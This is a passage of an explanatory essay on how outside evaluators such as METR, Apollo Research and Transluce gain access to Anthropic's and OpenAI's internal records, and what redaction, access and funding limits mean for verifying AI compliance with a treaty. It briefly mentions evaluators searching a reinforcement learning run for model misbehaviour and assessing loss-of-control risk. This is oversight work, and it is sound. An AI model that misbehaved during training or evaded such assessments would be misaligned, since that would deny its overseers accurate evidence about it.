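AI companies have begun to let some outsiders see internal records to assess the safety of AI systems. Although these arrangements are not meant for checking compliance with a treaty, they are the closest existing model for access to the evidence that trackers lack.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

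Information about compute is among the most likely to be withheld. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as its example of material too commercially sensitive to publish. METR's first report under the arrangement covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR conducted about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and reviewed internal data that included training compute. Outside trackers do not have this kind of evidence.

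METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

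Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The later report dealt with matters that competitors could exploit more directly, as a dispute over a training run probably would.

METR's terms have one clear advantage over secret panels. METR may disclose that a company has redacted something and whether a finding depends on it, so readers can discount the finding. Continuing access would also let outsiders examine new evidence after they report, which the Ruina panel's members could not do.

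OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

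The published terms differ between the assessors:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
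- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week pilot. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards. According to Mowshowitz, METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
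- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish findings as the work progresses.

Several of these rules would severely limit an assessor in a dispute over compute. An alleged secret run would produce an internal model, so an assessor bound by Transluce's terms could find the model but be unable to publish the finding. Under Apollo's terms, an employee's account of the true number of chips would not be enough unless the accused company confirmed it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

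OpenAI's limits on access may already matter for the questions the assessors were hired to answer. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo can at least explain this publicly, which is better than presenting an inconclusive result as reassuring.

A treaty would require access to laboratories in more than one country. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's assessments. It marks most of the work on American models as a partnership, but the studies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, as having "no company involvement". If outsiders had access only to American laboratories, they could clear an American company of an accusation but could not help with one against a Chinese company.

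### Who pays the trackers and assessors

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. He argues that an auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. He also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. This second objection is more serious for a treaty dispute, because an arbiter whose access ends when the accused company objects can report only on cooperative companies.

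Outside trackers do better on access and appointments, because they can count cooling fans without anyone's permission, but their funding is a weakness. Epoch AI also makes tests of AI ability, and OpenAI paid for one of them, FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch disclosed the funding only on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the test. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have insisted on being open with the contributors.

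Epoch has taken money from OpenAI, and it also estimates the capacity of the Stargate site that OpenAI uses. The payment was for FrontierMath, which has nothing to do with data centres, and there is no sign that it affected Epoch's estimates of compute. The old payment would be no reason to doubt a finding that OpenAI had exceeded a limit, but a finding that cleared OpenAI would deserve a closer look. The secrecy did more damage than the money, because readers cannot allow for a sponsor they don't know about.

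Epoch's published methods offer some protection, because a critic can recount the fans and redo the estimate with a different chip. SemiAnalysis has a commercial incentive to be accurate, since customers pay for its figures and may leave if they are wrong. But the public cannot check data that only customers see, and those customers may have a stake in the dispute.

Government funding would reduce outsiders' dependence on AI companies. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. But in a dispute between states, the money could come from the accusing government, as it did for many seismologists. Joint funding from several governments with opposing interests would be safer, but no such fund for AI trackers is known to exist.
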